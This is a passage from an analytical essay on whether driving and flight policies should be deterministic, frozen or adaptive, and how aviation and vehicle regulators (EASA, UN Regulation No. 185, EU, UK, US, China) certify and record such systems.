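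*Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) notes that pedestrians first judge a vehicle's intentions from cues such as its speed and distance, then look for confirmation. A driverless car has no driver to provide that confirmation, so it matters more that its motion is legible, meaning that people can tell from it what the car will do. A car that chooses its action at random can still be legible if it acts on the choice early and clearly, whereas a deterministic policy that brakes late can be hard to read. Legibility also makes a firm rule more effective, because people must notice a threat to be deterred by it.

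### Attackers who practise offline

An attacker with a copy of a car's image classifier can test thousands of stickers on pictures of a stop sign until one makes the classifier misidentify the sign. If the classifier is deterministic, every car that uses it will make the same mistake when it receives the same input.

One defence changes each image at random before classifying it, so that a pattern tuned to one version may fail on the next. Xie and colleagues randomly resized and padded images, and their method came second among 107 defence teams in a 2017 competition. But in 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner optimised their attacks over many random versions at once and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. An attacker may not need a reliable pattern, because one that works on 30 per cent of independent draws has a 97 per cent chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

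Randomness has been more useful for averaging than for concealment. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter classified many noisy copies of an image, took the majority answer and proved that small enough changes to the image could not alter it. Later theory weakened the case for randomness in the final answer. In 2023, Gnecco-Heredia and colleagues proved that for every random classifier with two possible answers, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust, though it may be hard to construct.

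### A lottery for unavoidable crashes

Some writers have also considered randomness for the sake of fairness. The philosopher Patrick Lin discussed a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A policy that minimises injury would hit the rider with the helmet. This would penalise that rider for taking care, and give riders who knew the policy a reason not to wear helmets. In 2014, Lin considered having the car choose at random, which would avoid the charge that the software discriminates. But he objected that automated cars are meant to make better decisions than people do, and that choosing at random defeats this purpose.

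Choosing at random also raises the average number of people hit when the groups at risk differ in size. A car that must hit either one person or five will hit one if it always chooses the smaller group. It will hit three on average if it chooses by a fair coin flip, and 1.67 if it uses a lottery weighted by group size, which spares the five with probability 5/6. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 for giving each person an equal chance even in such cases, but few safety engineers would accept two extra casualties on average to do so.

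A fixed rule can also avoid discrimination if it ignores who the people are. A car that always brakes hard in its own lane does not consider whether a rider is wearing a helmet. Chance already determines who is in the lane, so randomizing the car's choice would add little fairness. It would also leave the victim's family with the same explanation the passenger received when the car waited, a logged random number that caused the car's action but was not a reason for it.

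## What is lost when a policy is frozen for certification?

Waymo made its cars more assertive by replacing one fixed policy with another. In principle, a car could instead adjust its own parameters based on how other drivers respond to it. Certifiers of safety-critical systems are reluctant to allow this and prefer a frozen policy, because the evidence they approved is about that policy. If the policy changes afterwards, the old tests can't show whether it got better or worse.

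### How much old evidence carries over?

Suppose version 1 of the merging policy has completed 30,000 random merges without a failure, which supports a limit of 1 in 10,000 on its failure rate. Engineers then retrain it, and version 2 makes a different decision at some point in 1 per cent of merges. In the other 99 per cent, the two versions behave identically, so version 2 fails only where version 1 would have failed too. In general,

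F₂ ≤ F₁ + d,

where F₁ and F₂ are the failure rates and d is the share of merges in which the versions differ. With d = 0.01, the limit for version 2 is 1.01 per cent, about 100 times higher than for version 1.

The engineers can improve on this by testing version 2 only where it differs. If it passes 299 such merges in a row, its failure rate among them is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The change then adds at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, to the overall rate. Certifiers use the term impact analysis for finding out what a change affects and renewing only the evidence that depends on it. This requires two fixed versions to compare, so a policy that adjusted itself after every merge would need a new comparison each time.

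### What DO-178C assumes

Aviation has the strongest tradition of fixing behaviour before approval. DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that the FAA and EASA accept for aircraft software. It grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Developers refine the requirements until a programmer can write code directly from them, and record which requirement each piece of code implements. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that this approach assumes engineers can specify the system's behaviour explicitly, trace it and verify it with deterministic tests.

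At level A, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Take the written rule "merge if the gap is at least 28 metres and the car behind is closing at no more than 3 metres per second". Three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the gap condition fails, and one where only the closing-speed condition fails. If the testers forget the closing speed, the omission shows up as incomplete coverage. The measure is useless for a neural network, because the program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

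| What the standard expects | Does a frozen network meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software in service is the approved version | Yes, because the weights are a file that engineers can identify and protect |
| The same test gives the same result | Yes, if engineers control the hardware, the timing and the order of the arithmetic |
| Requirements specify the behaviour | Partly, because engineers can set limits and accuracy targets, but the details come from data |
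| Each piece of code serves a known requirement | No, because nobody can say which requirement a single weight serves |
| Coverage reveals what the tests missed | No |
| The software behaves on the aircraft as it did in development | Only with extra evidence, because training and flight use different computers and programs |

Freezing a policy gives certifiers a stable system to test, but it doesn't assure them that they have tested enough of its behavior. Near a decision threshold, a learned model can respond differently to similar inputs, so Bezzecchi and colleagues go too far in saying that it responds consistently.

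### EASA's substitute for traceability

EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024) proposes "learning assurance" to fill the gap. Developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the trained model meets its requirements, copes with disturbances and works on data it has not seen. Much of the evidence therefore concerns data rather than code. For example, the developer of a learned merging policy would have to show that the training data were correct and included enough lorries, wet roads and short gaps between vehicles.

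Reviewers can't judge whether data are complete without knowing what the data should cover. EASA asks developers to define an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed operational design domain for the learned component. The permitted range of one quantity can depend on another, so a merging policy's domain might include 25-metre gaps only at low closing speeds. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of the next issue, EASA calls this pair of domains a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace a decision to a written rule can at least check whether it occurred under the declared conditions.

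The domain provides a much weaker check than a requirement does. A requirement can specify that the car must wait at a 22-metre gap with a lorry close behind, whereas the domain shows only that the developers considered such gaps. How developers should meet EASA's objectives is also unsettled. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA does not prescribe tools or processes and proposes some.

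EASA treats explainability as a separate requirement, of two kinds. "Operational" explainability must give pilots and controllers explanations in time to be useful. "Development and post-operational" explainability is for engineers, certifiers and investigators, and is supported by recorded data. Neither kind requires a deterministic policy. If developers can't explain a model fully, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

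### Random outputs, repeatability and learning in service

Issue 02 applies to models trained offline and "frozen" at the time of approval, and it excludes online learning, in which a model keeps learning in service. Its statement of scope does not exclude models with random outputs. EASA lists the "stochastic origin" of learned models among the reasons people struggle to understand them, but this seems to refer to the training process rather than to whether the model chooses its actions at random.

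EASA seeks repeatability by controlling the version and the platform. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, developers must show that converting a trained model for the aircraft's computer does not degrade the model's behaviour. If they change that computer, they need a new impact analysis, even if every weight stays the same. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) also warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and asks how operators will detect deteriorating performance after deployment.

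Freezing a network does not qualify it for the most critical functions. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, only below levels A and B. It will accept unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, only at level D. The FAA is similarly cautious. It agreed on a method of compliance for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes, but this is a level D function and the pilot makes the decision.

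EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement does not mention random outputs, repeatability or learning in service. Developers can do all the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the resulting policy before approval, so adding reinforcement learning does not by itself allow policies that keep learning.

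The concept papers are not binding. EASA published its formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), it covers systems that assist people or work with them, including those based on supervised and unsupervised learning. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the framework to individual parts of aviation. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* base the whole task on Issue 02, so the first binding rules will probably also assume a frozen model.

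### Worn tyres and new junctions

A frozen policy cannot adjust its assumptions when conditions change. Suppose a car approaches a bend at 20 metres per second and can see 42 metres ahead. With a half-second reaction and a friction coefficient of 0.7, the car can stop in 39 metres. If worn tyres reduce the coefficient to 0.5, it needs 51 metres. A frozen policy that assumes 0.7 will keep approaching the bend too fast.

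But a frozen policy can still respond to any input its designers gave it. If the car estimates friction from wheel slip, a fixed rule can slow it down when friction is low. Flight control systems have long used fixed tables to adjust the strength of their response to speed and altitude. Airliners receive new navigation data every 28 days without new flight software, and a car can likewise receive a map of a new junction without a change to its policy.

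The loss is greatest when nobody anticipated the change, for instance when drivers discover a new way to cut in. Suppose engineers decide the contents of a release every 12 weeks and then spend four weeks validating it. Even if they find a fix for a new problem immediately, it takes ten weeks on average to release it. In a fleet that makes 300,000 trips a week, a problem that affects one trip in 1,000 would occur 3,000 times in that period.

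Certification has traditionally considered the harm a system causes when it fails, but not the harm it prevents. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that Proposed Issue 03 would allow a system that demonstrably makes operations safer to qualify for an assurance level one step lower, except where its failure would be most catastrophic. That could help the case for adaptation, but the developer of an adaptive system would have to demonstrate the benefit of behaviour the system has not yet learned.

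### Adaptive controllers in flight

Aircraft that adjust their own controls are much older than DO-178C. The third X-15, a NASA rocket plane, had a controller that raised its own gain, the strength of its response to an error, until it detected a slight oscillation. On 15 November 1967, after an electrical disturbance and with the pilot, Michael Adams, apparently disoriented, the aircraft went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin, but the controller kept the gain too high and a violent oscillation developed. The aircraft broke up, killing Adams.

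Later designs came with mathematical guarantees. In model reference adaptive control, engineers specify how the aircraft should respond, and the controller adjusts its gain k to reduce the error e between the actual and the specified response. In a simple case with one variable x, such as roll rate, the rule is

k(new) = k + γ e x Δt,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation and Δt is a short time step. If the aircraft rolls to the right faster than it should, e and x are both positive, so k rises and the controller resists the roll more strongly. In the ideal case, with continuous adjustment, engineers can prove that

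V = e² + (k − k*)²/γ

never increases, where k* is the gain that would give exactly the specified response. The error therefore can't grow without limit. But the proof assumes that the control surfaces respond instantly and that the aircraft matches the form of the equations. In the 1980s, Rohrs and colleagues showed in simulations that small effects left out of the equations could make such controllers unstable.

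NASA tested a more elaborate version on a modified F-15, with neural networks that adapted in flight. In tests that Bosworth and Williams-Hayes reported in 2007, engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. Adaptation generally improved the pitch response, but the pilot tended to set off a rolling oscillation. Pilots also adapt to the aircraft, so a proof about the software alone doesn't establish how the software and pilot will behave together. Hanson and colleagues later tried simpler controllers on an F/A-18. The simplest adapted only one parameter each for pitch and roll.

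In a 2008 review of certification, NASA's Stephen Jacklin found no agreed process for approving adaptive flight controls, no adequate tools for checking whether their learning would stay stable and converge, and no measures of acceptable performance in abnormal conditions. In a 2015 study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues traced the difficulty to the principle that developers must completely specify and verify correct behaviour before operation.

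Progress since then has come mainly outside civil certification. NASA's Space Launch System rocket, which first flew in November 2022, has a controller that adjusts its gain within fixed limits. From December 2022, the US military research agency DARPA and the Air Force flew learned policies in a modified F-16, with safety pilots on board. The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights, but made the changes between flights. For civil aircraft, the FAA's first approvals will also be for models that don't change after deployment.

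### Deterministic and still hard to certify

None of these difficulties requires any randomness. An adaptive policy with parameters θ can be written as two fixed functions:

a = μ(s, θ) and θ′ = U(θ, s, a, s′).

A car that keeps learning uses two functions. One chooses the action, and the other updates the parameters θ after the car sees the next state s′. If we count θ as part of the system's memory, the two functions together form a deterministic policy that never changes. An engineer with the initial parameters and a full log can replay every decision. But someone who tested the car in June has learned little about how it will behave with the parameters it has in December.

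Suppose the merging car starts with a minimum gap of 28 metres. It raises the minimum by 1 metre whenever the driver behind brakes hard, and lowers it by 0.1 metres after every other merge. If a proportion p of merges cause hard braking, the average change is zero when

p × 1 = (1 − p) × 0.1, or p = 1/11.

If shorter gaps cause more hard braking, the car will tend towards whatever minimum gap makes about 9 per cent of drivers brake hard. That figure follows from the sizes of the two adjustments, not from anyone's judgement of what is acceptable. The minimum will be lower where drivers are used to short gaps, so two cars of the same model may respond differently to the same 26-metre gap. If drivers get used to these merges and brake less, the minimum will fall further. Tests before release can't reveal this further fall because drivers have not yet encountered the fleet.

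The passenger's question also becomes harder to answer, since the car may have waited because of both the gap and several dozen earlier merges, most of them with other passengers.

### Approved versions

A common compromise is to learn offline. Developers collect data from the fleet, train and test a new version, and install it in every car. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing such software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must record whether the change affects any approved function and check that the software is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it. A change that affects the vehicle's approval requires an extension or a new approval. If an over-the-air update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or reach a safe state.

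The regulation also uses an identification number to link the installed software to the approval. This works well for a frozen policy, but if policies learn on board, two cars could have the same number and behave differently.

Developers can gather evidence on a new version through shadow operation, in which the version receives live sensor data and chooses actions but doesn't control the car. According to the blog post on EASA's Proposed Issue 03, the proposal allows for "shadow operations" as a source of service experience. For the merging car, shadow operation would let developers directly estimate d, the share of merges in which the versions differ.

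Shadow-mode logs are much less informative about whether the new version is safer when it differs from the approved one. If the approved version waits and the new version would have merged, the log does not show how the driver behind would have reacted to the merge.

A stochastic policy sometimes merges and sometimes waits in the same situation, so engineers can use its records to estimate how a new policy would have done. Suppose the approved policy merges at a given gap with probability 0.7 and the new one would do so with probability 0.9. Engineers can give each recorded merge a weight of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and each wait a weight of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. In 100 encounters with 70 merges and 30 waits, the weighted totals are 90 and 10, the average totals under the new policy. Averaging the recorded outcomes with these weights gives the estimate. This is impossible if the approved policy always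 waits, because there are no merges to weight. Engineers can get the missing evidence from simulators and test tracks, or randomise only between actions they have already shown to be safe.

### Adaptation within proven limits

Another compromise is to let the car adapt, but only among settings that engineers have checked in advance. If the merging car's minimum gap must stay between 25 and 35 metres, in steps of 0.1 metres, it has only 101 possible values. Engineers can verify the policy at each value, or treat the minimum gap as an extra input and cover the whole range in one proof. The minimum changes only between merges, so every merge uses one of the 101 verified policies, whatever the car has learned. But if conditions require a 23-metre minimum, the car has to wait for a new release.

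Flight controllers are harder to limit in this way because their gains change during a manoeuvre. An aircraft that is stable at every fixed gain in a range may still become unstable when the gain varies within that range. Similarly, a child on a swing gains height by changing posture at the right moments, although the swing would come to rest if the child held any one posture.

L1 adaptive control, which Cao and Hovakimyan introduced in 2006, filters the adaptive part of the command before it reaches the control surfaces. Under stated assumptions, engineers can calculate in advance how far the aircraft may depart from the intended response. NASA has flown such a controller on a scale model of an airliner. But in 2014 Ortega and Panteley argued that, in the cases they analysed, the controller converges to an ordinary linear one with fixed gains and performs no better. If they are right, its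 behaviour is easier to guarantee largely because it adapts very little.

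## What do the rules for automated vehicles require?

Regulators of automated road vehicles mostly require a safe result, evidence that the manufacturer controls its risks, and records of what happens on the road. They rarely examine the software as closely as aviation certifiers, who want to know which requirement each part of a program serves. When a rule comes close to requiring determinism, it usually does so for the tests or the installed version of the software, and hardly ever for how the policy chooses an action.

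### Can the same inputs give different actions?

The International Transport Forum's 2025 report has no legal force, but it deals directly with determinism. The Forum claims that machine-learning systems may behave differently on the same sensor inputs, and uses this to explain why certification is hard. It also cites non-determinism as a reason for caution where the possible harm is severe.

The four meanings of "deterministic" show why the claim is too broad. Random draws, unrepeatable execution and changing parameters can each make it true of a particular system, but none of them occurs in all machine learning systems. All learned policies follow rules that no person wrote, but that doesn't make their outputs vary. The Forum also reprints a comparison of human and machine abilities that rates hardware and software as "highly consistent and repeatable", which is hard to reconcile with the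 claim.

The source it cites also gives the claim little support. In *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022) define a non-deterministic process as one that can give different outputs for the same inputs, but they apply the definition mainly to training. They write that a finished model always gives the same output for the same input. They also mention that machine-learning systems can vary when they run, as the Apollo driving software did, but Apollo's variation came from the timing of messages, not from its planner.

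Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Qian and colleagues, who repeatedly trained models with the same procedure, data and software seed. The models' fairness measures varied by up to 12.6 per cent, and in some cases one model met a US legal threshold that another failed.

Suppose engineers train the merging network ten times in this way, and seven networks merge at a 30-metre gap while three wait. Each network is a deterministic policy, so if the manufacturer installs one of the three, the car will wait at that gap every time, although another training run would probably have produced a car that merges. Cooper and colleagues want lawyers to consider the range of models that a training process could produce, as well as the errors of the one in use. A vehicle regulator could likewise ask a developer to train several networks and report where they disagree. Disagreement at dangerous gaps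 would be a reason to test those gaps more thoroughly, and a sign that the next retrained version may behave differently there.

The Forum's other worry was that an AI system may rewrite its own code after certification. But according to a paper from the UN's work on vehicle rules, summarised in the GlobalAutoRegs database of vehicle regulations, regulated safety systems do not learn in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which the manufacturer has to validate and assess again. A draft UN resolution from 2023, also listed there, recommends that AI updates not significantly modify certified functions without renewed certification. The Forum is right that a self-modifying system would invalidate its own approval. That is a reason to freeze the policy, but it has no bearing on whether the frozen policy may sample its actions at random.

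### A recommendation to explain specific decisions

The Forum recommends that designers build AI systems that can explain how they reach specific decisions from specific inputs, so that known risks do not return. For example, engineers who know why a car braked too late can fix the cause.

The rest of the report expresses more doubt about whether developers can meet this demand. It says that machine learning opened up possibilities in complex, real-time driving that "more deterministic approaches could not fully cover". It also says that among the more sophisticated learning algorithms, those that work better are harder to interpret and explain. A chart of AI techniques illustrates this trade-off, but its axes run from minus to plus without units, so it shows an opinion rather than a measurement.

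Participants at the January 2023 meeting on which the report is based disagreed. They said that explainability and accuracy need not conflict, and that regulators should steer companies towards models that are explainable from the start instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards. The results for decision trees partly support both sides. Small trees lost little performance in simulated traffic, but the 30-entry gearbox table kept only about a quarter of the network's fuel savings. Whether there is a trade-off seems to depend on the task, so it is a poor basis for a general rule.

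The Forum also suggests that explainability should be one part of a broader system of accountability rather than its central part. Authorities could begin by collecting data on safety incidents. Models built to be explainable would help crash investigators but might expose developers' trade secrets, so the Forum proposes that an independent regulator or a third party manage investigations and disclose only the information needed for safety.

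### The UN rules and their legal status

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for two sets of rules on automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. There are two sets because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without such a system. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 agreement.

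Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. The draft will count as adopted, and enter into force the same day, unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months. It can't enter into force before late January 2027. Connected Automated Driving expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote (*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*), but that is wrong for No. 185.

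The Global Technical Regulation does not bind drivers or manufacturers by itself. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of the regulation. A party that decides it can't do so must tell the World Forum why.

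The central standard concerns the result. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the draft requires a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the manufacturer has to provide:

- a safety management system, meaning organised procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the vehicle's life;
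- results from virtual tests, test tracks and real roads;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task;
- monitoring and reports once the vehicles are in use.

A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the World Forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, 2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, also notes that the draft sets no single performance metric. The safety engineer Siddartha Khastgir calls the approach "technology neutral" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

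A technology-neutral rule lets developers choose either kind of policy, but the choice changes what the safety case must show. With the deterministic policy μ, the developer of the merging car has to argue that the one action the car takes in each state is acceptably safe. With the stochastic policy π, the argument has to cover both merging and waiting at a 30-metre gap. If merging there were dangerous, an assessor would take little reassurance from the car doing it only some of the time.

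### Gaps the UN has yet to fill

The rule-makers have already begun a second phase of work. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 that the group discuss end-to-end (single-model) systems. It acknowledged their benefits, such as flexible responses to traffic and less dependence on detailed maps. It was also concerned that people can see little of how these systems decide, that their behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators have difficulty finding the root cause of an accident. Japan wants the group to identify the issues, consider requirements specific to such systems, and then amend the rules if necessary. This suggests that the version adopted in June has no special requirements for them.

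Japan's list usefully keeps reproducibility, which a good log can provide, apart from visibility, which it can't.

The Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would cover data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. It would regulate the developer's procedures, avoiding the need for AI-specific test procedures and for a new approval each time the developer updates a model. Auditors would have to rely more on the process that produces new versions. Cooper and colleagues' work on training is a reason for caution, because the same process can produce models that behave differently.

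According to a British paper, sections 6 and 7 of No. 185 contain requirements for which section 8 has no specific assessment, and section 8 contains assessments that match no requirement. A manufacturer and an approval authority could therefore disagree about what evidence is enough, even when they agree about the software. The options raised in the paper are to align, simplify or remove section 8.

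A guidance document, also still a draft, is meant to reduce such disagreements by explaining the clauses and giving examples. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum was due to consider it in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. The draft adds no new obligations, as GlobalAutoRegs notes, so it could clarify a duty to explain decisions but not create one. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, a motoring federation, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

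### The European Union tests the whole vehicle

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, since 2022 and amended them in 2026. Under the original version, approval already depended mainly on results. Annex II requires the absence of unreasonable risk and gives an indicative limit of one death in 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify another measure.

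Nobody could establish such a rate before approval. To support it with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving ten hours a day, five and a half years. Annex III therefore combines several weaker kinds of evidence: an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and design documents, tests in chosen scenarios, checks on the credibility of simulations, and reports from vehicles in service. The audit requires an account of the system's design, which does not by itself explain why a car waited at a particular gap.

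Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that the regulation responds to opacity in three ways. Operational design domains limit where the vehicles may drive. Scenario tests evaluate the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms of its components. Road tests and surveillance after sale remove the clear boundary between testing and use. Eriksson concludes that type approval never resolves the uncertainty and that the public have become subjects in a continuing experiment.

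The analysis builds on three kinds of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell described in 2016: companies keep algorithms secret, most people lack the skills to read them, and learned models work in ways that don't match human reasoning. Eriksson adds a fourth, the opacity of behaviour that emerges when a system interacts with an open physical environment. A deterministic merging policy with three written rules would remove most of the second and third kinds, but not the fourth. Engineers who knew all three rules still wouldn't know how lorry drivers will react to thousands of such cars, so the policy would also need tests on real roads.

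The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets general requirements for high-risk systems, including record-keeping, transparency and consistent performance, but leaves type-approved vehicles largely to vehicle law. It doesn't add a separate duty to explain driving decisions. However, Article 109 requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future rules for automated vehicles, so those rules could still require explanations.

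### Tesla and the test of equivalent safety

The 2026 European dispute over Tesla's approval falls under different rules. Tesla applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, for approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which relies on a learned network but requires the driver to watch the road and remain responsible. The system is legally a driver assistance system, so neither Regulation 2022/1426 nor No. 185 applies to it.

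Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows an exemption for new technologies that don't fit existing technical rules. The manufacturer must describe the safety implications and supply test results that show at least an equivalent level of safety. A national authority can grant provisional approval valid only in its own country, though other countries may choose to accept it. Approval across the Union requires a decision by the Commission.

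Equivalence is again a standard for outcomes, which here depend on the driver as well as the software. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours and attentive drivers correct 99 per cent of these errors, leaving one uncorrected error in 100,000 hours. If a smoother system makes drivers less attentive and they correct only 90 per cent, uncorrected errors become ten times as frequent with the same network. Two authorities can therefore disagree about the safety of the same software because they expect drivers to behave differently. Making the policy deterministic would not settle that disagreement, although it might help drivers learn when to expect an error.

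### Britain sets a standard for risk

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also focuses more on results than on mechanisms. Under section 1, a vehicle must be capable of travelling autonomously "safely and legally". It is considered safe if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legal if the risk that it will break a traffic law is acceptably low. Section 2 requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without the vehicles.

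The Act's reference to an acceptably low risk is compatible with a stochastic policy. It gives no reason to treat a 1 in 10 million chance of running a red light differently if the chance comes from a random draw rather than a sensor error. The difference might matter a great deal to a court or a bereaved family, particularly if a designer had chosen the probability.

*Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022), by the government's advisers at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, goes further on explanation than the Act's basic test. It treats explainability as part of accountability, because regulators and investigators need to establish why a vehicle behaved as it did. The Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, not to assign blame. They will need data that lets them trace a decision, but they will not need a policy short enough to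 print. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

### American tests must be repeatable

The United States has no federal approval process for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can require a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk. Most of the standards concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA researched how to apply 81 of them to vehicles with automated driving systems.

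A future federal standard for driving would be difficult to write because 49 U.S.C. 30111, the law under which NHTSA sets standards, requires them to be stated in "objective terms". In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a case about crash-test dummies, a federal appeals court held that tests must be able to produce "identical results when test conditions are exactly duplicated". This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring determinism, but it applies to the test rather than the vehicle.

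A random policy could still cause the test to fail this requirement. Suppose a standard says that a car must wait at a 22-metre gap, and a car merges there with probability 0.02. Two inspectors who each run the test once will reach different verdicts about 4 per cent of the time. Running the test many times and setting a limit on the number of merges would reduce disagreement for most cars, but would not guarantee identical results. A deterministic policy makes a repeatable verdict possible if the sensors and timing don't vary enough to change the car's action.

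NHTSA's guidance on automated driving is currently voluntary. The agency began updating it in July 2026 and will take comments for a year. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible chapters for the update, including safety cases, testing, data and behaviour after a crash, but none devoted to explaining decisions.

### China controls the installed version

China also judges automated driving by safety, but its rules come closer to requiring a frozen policy. Since 2021, the industry ministry has barred manufacturers from adding or updating automated-driving functions through software without approval. A car that retrained itself on the road would be hard to reconcile with that rule. A car that sampled its actions at random from a frozen policy would not raise this problem, because its software would not change.

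In December 2025, the ministry granted permits to two models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, that can drive themselves on specified roads while a driver stays ready to take over. Broader requirements are to follow. According to GlobalAutoRegs' record of the January meeting, China's representative told UN officials that the national regulation builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

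### What a vehicle must record

Investigators can't replay a decision unless the vehicle kept the inputs. Existing rules differ greatly in how much they require.

| Rule | What the vehicle or company must provide | Enough to replay a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, paragraph 8 | The type and time of events such as activation, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | No |
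| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, Annex II, point 9 | Similar events for fully automated vehicles | No |
| California Vehicle Code, section 38750 | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | Partly |
| NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 | Reports of certain crashes | No |

An event record can establish whether the car or the driver was in control, which may decide who is liable, but not why the car made a particular maneuver, such as a merge. The 30 seconds of sensor data that California requires would help much more in explaining the maneuver, but investigators would also need the exact software version, any data the system had stored from earlier in the drive, the timing of its messages and any random numbers it used.

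China has had a mandatory standard for automated-driving data recorders, GB 44497-2024, since January 2026. Regulation No. 185 also requires data storage, and GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that the drafters amended the recording specifications shortly before the vote. In the United States, NHTSA asked in 2026 to continue its crash-reporting scheme for three years, with simpler requirements and more emphasis on safety-critical information.

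A manufacturer sued over a crash may also have the crash record without the software needed to interpret it. This could happen if driving systems were approved as separate units, which suppliers could then sell to several car makers. Britain has raised this possibility. Separate approval would avoid repeated assessments, but according to the British paper, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility might be unclear.

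### Is a safe outcome enough?

The argument for regulating outcomes is that rules exist to protect people. Suppose a readable merging policy would injure ten people a year across a fleet and an unreadable one would injure four. Requiring readability would cause six more injuries a year, and a readable policy would not help the people injured. Requiring determinism could also exclude good policies, while allowing any deterministic policy that drives badly.

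Regulators already license human drivers by outcome, without requiring an account of how their brains work. The International Transport Forum compares approval of automated vehicles to a driving licence, which requires a physical fitness check, a knowledge test and a practical test. Regulators can also watch for warning signs before people are hurt. A European Commission study, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such signs on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because near-crashes are more common than crashes, monitoring them can reveal a dangerous policy sooner.

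Critics reply that nobody knows the outcome when the decision has to be made. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 74 million miles, according to figures the Forum cites. An automated fleet would need to drive some 222 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse, and a major software update could make part of that evidence obsolete. A fair comparison is also hard because robotaxis tend to be newer than other cars and to drive on selected roads. If an automated car brakes without reason and a human driver runs into it, the human may be held legally responsible, and the statistics will then not show that the car was at fault.

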